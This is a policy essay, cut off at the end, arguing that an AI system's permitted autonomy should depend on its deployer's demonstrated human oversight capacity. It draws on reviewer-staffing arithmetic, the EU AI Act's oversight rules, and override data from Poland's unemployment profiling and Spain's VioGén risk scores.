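# Making permitted AI autonomy depend on demonstrated human oversight capacity

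## How AI permissions are set, and what oversight capacity means

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people monitor an AI system's actions or decisions and can correct, refuse or stop them. Governments and companies rely on it as a safeguard where software reads medical scans, screens loan applications or spends money on a firm's behalf. They usually decide how much oversight a system needs based on the risk it poses. They mostly leave it to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system (as distinct from the developer that built it), to determine whether the assigned people can keep up with the software. A capacity condition is a rule that limits a system's permitted autonomy to what the deployer's reviewers have shown they can handle.

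Suppose two lenders run the same model on the same number of loan applications. The law puts both in the same risk tier and requires people to review the decisions, but one lender has 17 trained reviewers and the other has two. A rule based only on the tier would allow both lenders the same autonomy.

### Autonomy and risk tiers

Autonomy here means how much a system may do before a person must approve, and at what volume. Researchers also use the word in other ways. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, reserve it for sustained control in which a system selects and revises its own actions under delegated authority. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks autonomy by the role left to the user. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser or a payment service. Near the top of the paper's five-level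 scale, the user is an "approver", and the agent needs consent only after a failure or for a risky step. At the top, the user is an "observer" with activity logs and an emergency off switch.

Neither definition includes volume, though a reviewer's work depends heavily on it. An agent that needs consent for every refund has little autonomy under either definition, but reviewing 50,000 refunds a day is a very different job from reviewing 50.

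A risk tier is a class that a law or a developer assigns to a system based on its use or capabilities, and it sets the rules the system must meet. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) grades systems on capability, autonomy and domain. A system that runs for long periods with delegated authority moves towards Tier 3 even if its capabilities alone would put it in Tier 2. Tiers can also apply to single actions. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), an agent may read low-risk data with only a log entry, but it needs fresh approval from the owner for payments, deletions and external messages.

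The tier then determines the kind of oversight. In *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), a typical example, fraud detection may run while a person monitors it, credit approval needs a person's review, and in life-critical settings the software only supports a human decision. All of these schemes classify the system and its actions, so an organization could apply them without knowing how many reviewers it has.

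### Before, during and after the action

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. They judge its effectiveness by whether harms become rarer and less severe, so assigning someone to oversee a system is very little evidence that the oversight works.

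People can intervene at three points, and the demands on their time differ a good deal.

Requiring a person's approval before an AI acts gives the most protection against irreversible mistakes. But the reviewer time needed grows in direct proportion to the number of actions, and the work stops while the AI waits for approval.

With live monitoring, the system acts within preset limits while a person watches and can stop it. The watcher's workload depends on how much one person has to watch and how quickly things go wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a conceptual paper on software security, suggests comparing the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If the available time is shorter, a person can't approve each action, and the choice is between letting the system act within preset limits and not automating at all. Some processes are too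 fast even for live monitoring. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) gives the example of a car's fuel injection, which engineers must control by design.

Checking afterwards covers sample audits, appeals and corrections. It suits errors that are easy to reverse, such as a fraudulent payment that a bank can recover, but it is a poor safeguard against irreversible ones, such as the deletion of a database with no backup.

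Manheim and Homewood would call approval "control" because it prevents failures, and they mostly keep "oversight" for governance and later review. The EU's AI Act uses "oversight" more broadly, to include intervening in a system and interrupting it, and this broader meaning is the relevant one for a permission rule.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that when a tightly bounded system takes a high volume of actions, auditing a sample of them would catch more errors than having people approve each one, because people who approve actions all day stop checking them. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and reports no experiment. If it is right, a regulator who simply demanded more approvals could make oversight worse.

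### Three measures of oversight capacity

Oversight capacity is the volume of AI activity that a given group of people can review in time and with a stated accuracy. Measuring it takes three numbers:

- Staffing: how many trained reviewers are on duty, and how many minutes of review each can do.
- Turnaround: the time from a request for human review to the reviewer's answer.
- Audit accuracy: the detection rate, meaning the share of real errors that reviewers catch. A deployer can estimate it with a planted-error test, which slips cases known to be wrong into the reviewers' normal work.

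An oversight office can score well on headcount, turnaround time or error detection and still be failing. Forty reviewers can satisfy a headcount rule while missing most errors. Turnaround is even easier to game, because reviewers are fastest when they click "approve" without reading anything. A team that catches 95% of errors does little good if a week's backlog means it reviews payments days after the money has left the account.

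The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject, is a poor measure of oversight capacity, though most software logs it. It counts rejections of good outputs along with bad ones. A 2% override rate might also reflect either diligent review of a system that errs 2% of the time or very lax review of one that errs 20% of the time. At most, the rate can expose extreme cases. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing its outputs.

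Where nothing better exists, Manheim and Homewood suggest combining such numbers by multiplying coverage, detection and remediation. If reviewers look at half of a system's outputs, catch 60% of the errors in that half, and correct 90% of those before they do harm, the safeguard stops 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 27%, of all errors. This assumes that errors are spread evenly; a deployer that sends the riskiest half to its reviewers should do better. Because the terms are multiplied, the result will be close to zero if any one of them is, however high the others are.

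The numbers are also meaningful only if a reviewer's "no" has some effect. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) says reviewers need expertise, authority and the practical capacity to act, and warns that oversight can otherwise become formal compliance.

### How many reviewers a workload needs

The staffing arithmetic is short:

reviewers needed = reviews per day × minutes per review ÷ usable minutes per reviewer

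If an office must complete 1,200 reviews a day at four minutes each, it has 4,800 minutes of work. A reviewer's seven-hour day is 420 minutes, but if breaks, training and meetings take up 30% of it, 294 minutes are left for reviewing. Dividing 4,800 by 294 gives 16.3, so the office needs 17 reviewers.

With eight people, the office has 2,352 minutes for the same 1,200 cases, or just under two minutes per case. The lender with two reviewers has 588 minutes. It can give each case 29 seconds, or review 147 cases properly and leave the other 1,053 unreviewed.

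*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) states the general constraint that the number of items times the minutes needed to review each one must not exceed the reviewer time available. Beyond that limit, some items go unreviewed or every item gets less scrutiny, and more errors get through. The institution may not notice, because it learns only of the errors it catches. Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis, but evidence from patent examination supports the link between time and quality. When patent examiners are promoted and given fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less often valid.

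In a small exercise reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

A system's headline accuracy is a poor guide to how much human review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At 10,000 tasks a day and four minutes a review, the first system would need 54 reviewers and the second 41.

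The figure for minutes per review is even less reliable. A deployer that reports two minutes when it should report four halves its staffing requirement on paper. The figure is meaningful only if reviewers working at that pace reach the stated detection rate, so staffing and accuracy have to be measured together.

### Queues and peaks

Seventeen reviewers is the minimum, and it leaves little spare time. With 4,800 minutes of work and 4,998 minutes of capacity, they are busy 96% of the time. Requests arrive unevenly, and a burst creates a backlog that reviewers can clear only in spare time after it, since idle time earlier in the day can't be saved. The busier the team is, the longer each backlog lasts and the more likely it is that another burst will arrive before it clears.

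*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) presents a mathematical model of people reviewing AI output. In the model, the average wait for review grows with the share of time reviewers are busy divided by the share they are idle. That ratio is 1 when reviewers are busy 50% of the time, 4 at 80%, and 24 at 96%. At 100%, the wait grows without bound.

For a large team with four-minute cases, even a ratio of 24 means a wait of only minutes if average demand stays steady within each day and from one day to the next, but it rarely does. The table shows what happens in the example if one day brings 1,500 requests and demand then returns to 1,200.

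| Reviewers | Full reviews possible per day | Busy share on a normal day | Time to clear the extra cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,176 | 102% | Never; the backlog keeps growing |
| 17 | 1,249 | 96% | About five working days |
| 20 | 1,470 | 82% | The next day |
| 24 | 1,764 | 68% | No backlog |

So one resignation makes an adequately staffed office fall further behind every day, and one busy day causes a week of delays in the 17-person office. Real peaks can be far larger. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, according to Naito. Staffing for the yearly average would not have been enough that month. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

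Besides causing delays, a long queue makes it rational for reviewers to check less in Bartolucci and Vivo's model, because each minute spent on one case holds up all the others. Simulated reviewers accepted drafts with up to an 11% perceived chance of error in an ordinary mix of cases, and up to 33% in a riskier mix. These figures come from assumed parameters rather than observations of an office, but their direction fits the evidence on patent examiners. The result is a concern because busy periods, such as the end of a financial quarter, often bring the hardest cases.

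### Automation bias and loss of vigilance

Reviewers who have enough time can still judge badly. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Very experienced readers rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers fell from about 80% to 20%. The effect was large at every level of experience, but the AI was simulated and was wrong on 12 of the last 40 images, so, as *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions, the figures do not carry over directly to clinics.

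Attention also fades during long monitoring. In experiments that Norman Mackworth began publishing in 1948, people watching for occasional signals missed more of them after the first half hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the work since then. Researchers still argue over whether tired observers become worse at telling a signal from noise or just more reluctant to report one. In Mackworth's studies, a half-hour break, an interruption such as a telephone call, or feedback on performance helped, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. A reviewer is therefore not equally effective throughout the 294 minutes, and a schedule without breaks may yield less oversight than a shorter one.

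### Adding capacity to the risk tier

The proposal keeps risk tiers and adds a second condition. The tier would set the most autonomy a system may have in a given use, and measured oversight capacity would determine how much of that autonomy a deployer can use. The lender with 17 reviewers could run 1,200 reviewable decisions a day, ideally with a few more staff for the peaks. The lender with two reviewers would be limited to about 147 a day until it hired more people or showed that fewer decisions needed review. A large staff would not allow either lender to do anything the tier forbids.

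The published advice closest to a capacity condition is in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Australian government commissioned from the Gradient Institute, a research body. It advises organisations to set a maximum sustainable load per reviewer for each risk tier and period, and to track how long items have been in the queue, how often reviewers override the system and how many planted errors they catch. If the load exceeds the limit, the organisation must slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. Deployers apply this advice to themselves, whereas a capacity condition would make it a term of the permission.

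A more common proposal is to base an AI system's autonomy on its reliability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability. A capacity condition instead requires evidence about the people overseeing the agents. The two approaches are reasonably compatible, since a more reliable agent should need fewer reviews. But reviewers still need to be tested when agents are reliable, because people check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of the errors that remain.

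*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that deployers will not hold back on their own when review falls behind. The cost of automating a task keeps falling while the cost of having an expert verify the result rises, so firms have a strong incentive to deploy without verification and let hidden risks build up.

A harder objection is that hiring reviewers cannot keep pace with the work. Naito calculates that if the review load grows 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers would absorb only 2.6 years of growth. The calculation is about institutions such as patent offices and courts, which accept submissions from anyone and cannot control the volume, whereas a company running its own agents can reduce how much work they produce.

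## The EU AI Act: oversight required by risk class

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems into risk tiers and requires human oversight in the high-risk tier. It also describes in some detail what the overseers must be able to do, so it is a good comparison for a capacity condition. For example, a retailer might use software to rank 3,000 job applications received in one week of a hiring campaign, with two recruiters overseeing the ranking.

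### How hiring software becomes high-risk

An AI system can count as high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its purpose appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes credit scoring, education and recruitment. The purpose matters more than the technology. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with a system that ranks job applicants.

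A developer can seek an exemption by arguing that its Annex III system poses no significant risk of harm, but it must document that assessment and register the system. The exemption does not cover software that profiles people, which normally includes software that ranks applicants by their personal histories.

Having people check the ranking doesn't lower the tier either. In draft guidelines from 2026, the European Commission says a system stays in the high-risk tier however closely people are involved, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high-risk AI systems* explains that a reviewer cannot change a system's purpose or the area in which it operates. This seems right, since a company could otherwise escape the tier by naming one reviewer on a form. But it also means that, as with the two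 lenders, the number of reviewers doesn't affect the tier.

Some employers will also have the obligations of the developer, which the Act calls the "provider". Data Protection Report notes that a company can become a provider by creating its own agent to sift CVs or by putting its brand on someone else's high-risk system. Agents are now easy to set up, so employers who think of themselves as customers could become providers.

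### What the developer must build in

The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". A developer can build them into the software or specify them for the deployer to carry out. Together they must enable the overseers to:

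- understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse an output;
- stop the system safely.

The developer of the retailer's software might warn that rankings are unreliable for foreign qualifications, show which parts of a CV raised or lowered an applicant's position, and let recruiters move people up the list.

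A recruiter could have all five abilities but lack the time to use them. The power to override is especially weak when the system ranks applicants, because the worst errors are good applicants placed near the bottom, and recruiters have no reason to open those files. A recruiter who reads only the top 50 of 3,000 applications sees 1.7% of them and will almost never find such an error.

The duty on automation bias has a different weakness, an uneven division of responsibility between developers and deployers that Laux and Ruschemeier describe in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. The developer has the explicit duty to enable awareness of the bias, but the deployer decides how many cases a reviewer gets and how often the reviewer takes a break.

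### What the employer must do

Article 26 sets out the retailer's own duties as a deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also follow the developer's instructions for use and monitor how the system operates. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the authorities.

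The article's closest term to capacity is "support", which it doesn't define. A regulator could read the word to include enough time and colleagues, but the next paragraph preserves "the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities", so the retailer chooses how many recruiters to assign.

The developer could narrow that choice. If its instructions stated that one recruiter should review no more than 60 applications a day, the retailer would have to take measures to comply, because Article 26 makes the instructions binding on deployers. Developers could therefore set caseload limits without any change to the law. But they compete for customers, and a staffing requirement makes a product harder to sell.

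The amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also softened a separate duty on AI literacy. Article 4 originally required all developers and deployers to ensure that their staff had enough of it, but they now have to take measures to support its development. Article 26 is still stricter about the people who oversee high-risk systems, so the retailer's recruiters need training even if the rest of its staff get only written guidance.

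### What an inspector would find on file

The developer of hiring software normally assesses its own compliance, without an outside certifier. It must keep technical documentation that lets the authorities check the assessment, including the oversight measures. The retailer using the software must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent that it controls them. The retailer must also tell workers' representatives and affected workers before it uses the system at the workplace, and tell applicants that the system is being used on them.

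Logs could provide some evidence of oversight capacity. The *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, recommends recording both the action the system proposed and the one the responsible person finally took. An inspector could calculate an override rate from those two entries. If the logs also recorded when a recruiter opened and closed each file, the inspector could estimate the minutes spent on each review. Neither figure would show how many errors the recruiters missed.

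A public employer, such as a city council, would have more to report, because public bodies and some private deployers must assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment covers how often the deployer intends to use the system and how it will carry out human oversight. The council could use this information to calculate whether it has enough oversight capacity for the intended use, but Article 27 does not require it to. It must then send the completed questionnaire to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, as the European Commission's *Article 27* page sets out.

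The questionnaire is still a draft and could change. The European Commission published it in November 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. Adding questions about the number of reviewers and their expected caseload would be an easy way to collect data on oversight capacity, although the questionnaire would mostly not cover private retailers.

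### The missing numbers

Articles 14 and 26 set no limit on cases per reviewer, no maximum turnaround time and no required detection rate.

If reading an application properly takes five minutes, the retailer's 3,000 applications take 15,000 minutes. At 294 usable minutes a day, that is 51 days of work for one person, or more than five weeks for the two recruiters. If they had to finish in the week, they would have 59 seconds per application. This would be true even if both recruiters were competent, well trained and free to overrule the software, and the retailer could show an inspector a certificate for each of them.

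The Act doesn't clearly permit this. An authority could argue that two people cannot "effectively" oversee 3,000 rankings a week, or that they lack the necessary support. But it would have to make that argument without a benchmark, probably after something had gone wrong, against a company that could say it had followed the text. The IAPP article reports that teams asked to document their human oversight point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

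Gaube and colleagues also observe that proposals for human oversight typically don't specify what it should entail. In the opinion article *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody says how to provide the competent person the rules require or how to enforce the requirement. This complaint is slightly overstated, given the list of abilities in Article 14, but it is fair about staffing.

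National governments may be able to add some of what is missing. Article 2(11), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets member states keep or introduce rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers. A government could try to use it to set a caseload limit for people overseeing software that evaluates staff. It is less clear whether the provision would cover job applicants, who are not yet workers.

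### The two-person rule for biometric identification

The Act sets a minimum number of human reviewers in only one case. Article 14(5) covers remote biometric identification, in which software identifies a person by comparing a face or other physical trait with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people, each competent, trained and authorised for the task, have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule does not cover software that only confirms a person's claimed identity, such as a phone's face lock.

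Suppose a football stadium compares spectators' faces with a list of banned fans, and the software flags 300 possible matches on the day of a game. If each check takes three minutes, verifying every match once takes 900 minutes, which requires four reviewers with 294 usable minutes each. Verifying every match twice takes 1,800 minutes and requires seven reviewers. The rule requiring two reviewers per match therefore roughly doubles the staff the stadium needs. But it doesn't limit how many matches each reviewer handles, so the stadium could still give all the work to two people who confirm matches without properly checking them.

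How much accuracy the second person adds depends on how "separately" the two reviewers work. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4%. Their mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, because both see the same two similar faces and know that the software has declared a match. If the second reviewer can also see the first one's answer, the combined error rate could be close to 20%.

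The logging rules are also stricter for these systems. Article 12 requires their logs to record when each use began and ended and who verified the results. An inspector could use these logs to calculate how many matches each person confirmed per hour, which the Act does not guarantee for hiring software.

The two-person requirement has a large exception. It does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these settings, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refused entry. Police who search recorded footage for suspects have other duties, including obtaining authorisation and reporting annually on their use of the system, but neither requires a second person to check each match.

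So the EU has already accepted that a law can specify how many people must check an AI output. It imposes this requirement for only one use, does not require either person to be tested, and allows the state to opt out.

### Start dates and late standards

None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. The rules for Annex III uses, including recruitment, were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU adopted a delay on 8 July 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which Parliament's research service updated in October 2026. There is no known case yet in which an authority has decided what "necessary support" means.

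Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. A harmonised standard is one that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request and the EU then lists in its Official Journal. Companies that follow one are presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. For many developers, the standard will matter more in practice than the article it interprets. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

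Human oversight was originally going to share a standard with logging and transparency, but it now has its own draft, which the German standards body DIN published in August 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The table of contents is promising because it shows that the committee is at least considering turnaround and caseload, with clauses on "reaction timeframe" and "overload and conflict". Other clauses cover reviewing who has been assigned to oversight and "testing for automation bias". For biometric identification, there are clauses on the two reviewers' independence and competence.

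The clauses may still change, because public comments on the draft closed only on 7 October 2026, according to DIN. The draft is "primarily intended" for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to the scope note in BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*. If the testing clause binds only developers, a developer could pass with its own well-rested testers, and the retailer's two recruiters would never take the test.

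Outsiders have also had trouble following how these clauses are written. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### How an authority could test oversight

The Commission's draft guidelines cover which systems are high-risk and treat oversight as a condition of compliance. The AESIA guide is more useful as a method for testing overseers, though it isn't legally binding. It recommends that developers include a "forced error" mode that makes the system produce some wrong outputs. In one example, software that helps officials award social aid proposes an amount that doesn't fit a family's income and needs, and the official has to notice the error, mark it as wrong and enter the right range. Deployers would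 run such tests before launch and as part of training.

AESIA would allow this mode only in test environments, because a deliberate error in live work could cause a real one. That worry is reasonable for an insulin pump, the guide's other example. But an official in a training session probably knows that errors are coming and has no families waiting. The result would show whether the official can catch an error under good conditions, but it would be weak evidence of how many they catch on a normal workday with 200 files to clear.

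For high-risk uses, the same guide usually recommends that a person validate every action, even at high volume. It gives no way to work out how many people this takes. A deployer that followed the recommendation with too few staff would get the rushed approvals it is meant to prevent.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways testing could develop. With a checklist, an auditor would confirm that the overseer has received training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. This is cheap, and the retailer would pass. In an empirical test, overseers would monitor a system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they detected bad outputs and overrode them correctly. The sources for this approach include Ben Green, who has surveyed government oversight policies. Langer, Lazar and Baum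 suggest starting with a checklist and adding an empirical test if doubt remains.

### The case for leaving capacity open

Legislators had reasons to avoid numerical limits. Article 14 covers very different kinds of work. Langer and colleagues note that overseeing an autonomous vehicle may require hours of vigilance, while overseeing hiring or credit decisions may require training in ethical reasoning. A limit of 60 cases a day could be far too strict for simple applications and dangerously loose for complicated medical files. A fixed ratio would also become outdated as software improved.

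Cost is the other main argument. A proper experiment needs people who know how to design and interpret user studies, and a deployer might have to repeat it after every software update or change of staff. Most EU companies are small or medium-sized, and most of those are micro or small. The 2026 amendments were largely meant to reduce their compliance burden.

These arguments are strong against writing a single staffing ratio into the Act, but weaker against requiring each deployer to state its own expected caseload, minutes per review and turnaround, and to show that the three are compatible. The retailer's calculation takes a few minutes and doesn't require a psychologist. Measuring a detection rate takes more work, but a small deployer with 20 decisions a week has few to check, and regulators could reserve full tests for deployers with large caseloads or severe possible harms.

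Vague standards also do harm, much of it to small companies. Langer and colleagues expect that without testable standards, firms that cannot afford a compliance department will be unsure what the law requires, and some may not use AI at all. Yet virtually any arrangement could pass, because a company can always argue afterwards that its oversight was the best possible. A careful small firm might therefore stay out of the market while a careless one continues with weak oversight.

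### Three other rules on human involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, legislation and explicit consent. European data protection authorities have advised that token human involvement doesn't exempt a decision from the article. They say the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, and a ranking that recruiters almost always follow might be treated the same way. An academic quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* suggests that companies look to the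 GDPR when they plan oversight. This is a good suggestion, because a recruiter with 59 seconds can hardly consider all the relevant data. But the test sets no numerical threshold for meaningful involvement, and a regulator or court will usually apply it after the decision.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which applies to federal departments, relies on tiers much more openly than the EU AI Act does. A department fills in a questionnaire about its system, and the score places the system at one of four impact levels. At the two lower levels, software may make the decision without direct human involvement. At the two higher levels, a person must make the final decision. Training requirements also rise with the level, and at the highest level the department must have a way to verify that staff have completed the training. The directive is clearer than Article 14 about when a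 person must decide, and an official can apply it without interpreting a word like "effectively". Like Article 14, however, it doesn't limit how many decisions one official may handle, so a department could comply whether that official signs 40 final decisions a day or 900.

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to measuring oversight capacity, in its rules on content moderation. Article 42 applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Twice a year, they must publish how many people they assign to content moderation for each official EU language, along with those people's qualifications, training and support. They must also report the median time taken to act on notices and to decide complaints, and the number of decisions reversed after a complaint. The breakdown by language can reveal gaps that a total would hide. For example, 2,000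 moderators are of little use to Estonian users if only one of them reads Estonian. Accuracy indicators are also required, but they cover the automated moderation tools and not the moderators. Reversed decisions are the nearest thing to a human error rate, but they miss every mistake that nobody complained about. The platforms only have to disclose these numbers. Article 42 sets no minimum number of moderators and doesn't reduce how much a platform may automate if it has too few.

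## Government algorithms: officials who rarely overrule the software

Public agencies were using software to recommend decisions long before the AI Act, with an official who could accept or change each recommendation. Some agencies have recorded how often officials make changes. In Poland's job centres, officials changed about one recommendation in 170.

### Poland's profiles for unemployed people

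In 2014 Poland's labour ministry gave job centres a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the kinds of help they could apply for. According to *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, between 2% and 5% of people were in the first profile, meant for those likely to find work quickly. About two thirds were in the second, which had the widest choice of support. Around 30% were in the third, including people with a disability, a chronic illness or an addiction, and job centres offered this group very little.

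The program scored the answers to 24 questions. It took eight answers from the office's records, such as age, sex and time out of work. A counsellor asked the other 16 and picked each answer from a list. The program added the points into two totals, one for "distance from the labour market" and one for readiness to work, and compared them with fixed cut-offs. The ministry had tuned this formula to produce a target split, which an internal report from 2013 gave as 60% of people in the second profile and 20% in each of the others. The score was therefore partly a way to share out a limited budget.

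Counsellors could change the result, but they had to type in a justification, and an on-screen warning reminded them that the system recorded every change. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite a 2015 ministry figure showing that counsellors changed the profile in 0.58% of cases. About half of the counsellors had never used the option.

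Lack of time explains much of this. In 2014 each counsellor had an average of 234 unemployed people to serve. The average profiling interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask, and in 2015 more than two thirds of interviews took four minutes at most. Taking another five minutes to justify changing a profile would have more than doubled the length of most 2015 interviews. AlgorithmWatch adds that staff feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned the change.

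The 0.58% figure leaves out some human judgment, because counsellors could also influence the score through the answers they entered. One question about obstacles to finding work had 22 possible answers, but homelessness and a criminal record were not among them. For a homeless client, one counsellor chose "too much competition" if the main problem seemed to be the lack of an address, and a lack of job-seeking skills if it seemed to be personal hygiene. These choices could affect someone's profile without being recorded as an override. Clients couldn't see the list of answers, so they couldn't correct the counsellor's choice, and they had no right to appeal against the profile.

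A later study of the scheme, *How context matters* (2025), argues that research on oversight has concentrated on people's cognitive limits and neglected their working conditions. It finds that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all shaped what Polish caseworkers did. Working conditions matter for a capacity condition because even a skilled counsellor may accept every profile if they have to justify each change.

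The counsellors' power to override did little to fix the scheme, and other institutions ended it. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the profiling ineffective and said it could lead to discrimination. In a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres called it useless in their daily work. The Human Rights Commissioner took the case to the Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2018 that an act of parliament should have specified the personal data the tool used. The government abolished the scheme in 2019. The ruling was about procedure, so a scheme with the same rushed interviews could have continued if parliament had specified the data in an act.

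### Spain's risk scores for domestic violence

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported abuse by a partner will suffer it again. The score leads to a package of protection measures. At the lowest levels, officers occasionally make discreet checks on the woman, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020). At the highest levels, they may give her an alarm button, track the aggressor's movements or guard her home. Officers can raise a score if they believe the danger is greater, but a 2014 study found that they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases.

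The auditing organisation Eticas offered the Spanish government a free, confidential audit several times from 2018. The ministry took no action, so Eticas did an external audit by reverse engineering, with help from the Ana Bella Foundation. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk* also gives the 95% figure. Of the women Eticas interviewed, 80% reported problems with VioGén, and only 35% knew their score. The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) notes that the audit relied on limited data, while critics of the more favourable published research object that its authors work on the tool with the government.

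In 2024, Spanish officials still put the figure at about 95%, according to *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*, a New York Times investigation carried by The Star. Either police practice barely changed in ten years or people have been repeating an old estimate.

The same article reports that about 14% of women whom the algorithm scored as low risk later reported new harm, or 140 out of every 1,000. If officers had raised the scores of 50 of those 1,000 women (5%), and every change had been right, at least 90 women would still have had a score that turned out to be too low. Some of those attacks may have given no warning that an officer could have noticed, so these cases may not all reflect careless reviews.

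The figures on killings are even harder to interpret. By 2024, current or former partners had killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. In a judicial review of 98 of these cases, 55 of the women had scores of negligible or low risk. But if, say, 80% of all women in the system had such scores, women with low scores would be underrepresented among the dead. Women with high scores also get more protection, which should prevent some killings.

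### What an override rate can show

An override rate of 0.58% or 5% does not by itself prove that officials were failing to do their job, because the number of overrides needed depends on how often the software is wrong. Suppose two job centres, A and B, each profile 10,000 people, and staff at both change 58 profiles, but the software makes few errors at A and many at B. The override rate is 0.58% at both, even though staff at B had many more errors to correct.

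| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong profiles from the software | 50 | 1,000 |
| Profiles that staff change | 58 | 58 |
| Errors that staff catch | 45 | 50 |
| Correct profiles that staff spoil | 13 | 8 |
| Override rate | 0.58% | 0.58% |
| Detection rate | 90% | 5% |
| People left with a wrong profile | 18 | 958 |

An inspector who saw only the override rates could not tell the two offices apart.

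The override rate is more useful when the software's error rate is known, because staff can't catch more errors than the number of decisions they change. If 10% of the Polish profiles were wrong, counsellors caught at most 5.8% of the errors. If 1% were wrong, they could have caught up to 58%. Nobody knows which is closer, because the ministry tested versions of its formula until one produced the planned split between profiles and never established which profile would have been right for a given person. The best evidence of weak oversight in Poland is therefore the four-minute interviews and the fact that counsellors nationwide accepted more than 99% of the tool's results even though many offices called it useless.

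Some official guidance nevertheless treats frequent agreement as a problem in itself. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, notes that European and British data protection guidance warns that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the software too often. A regulator who turned this warning into a quota would cause errors. If the quota were at least 5% of profiles, Office A's staff would have to change 500. Only 50 are wrong, so they would spoil at least 450 correct ones.

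### Frequent overrides that did not prevent discrimination

People can also reject much of the software's advice and still fail as a safeguard. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

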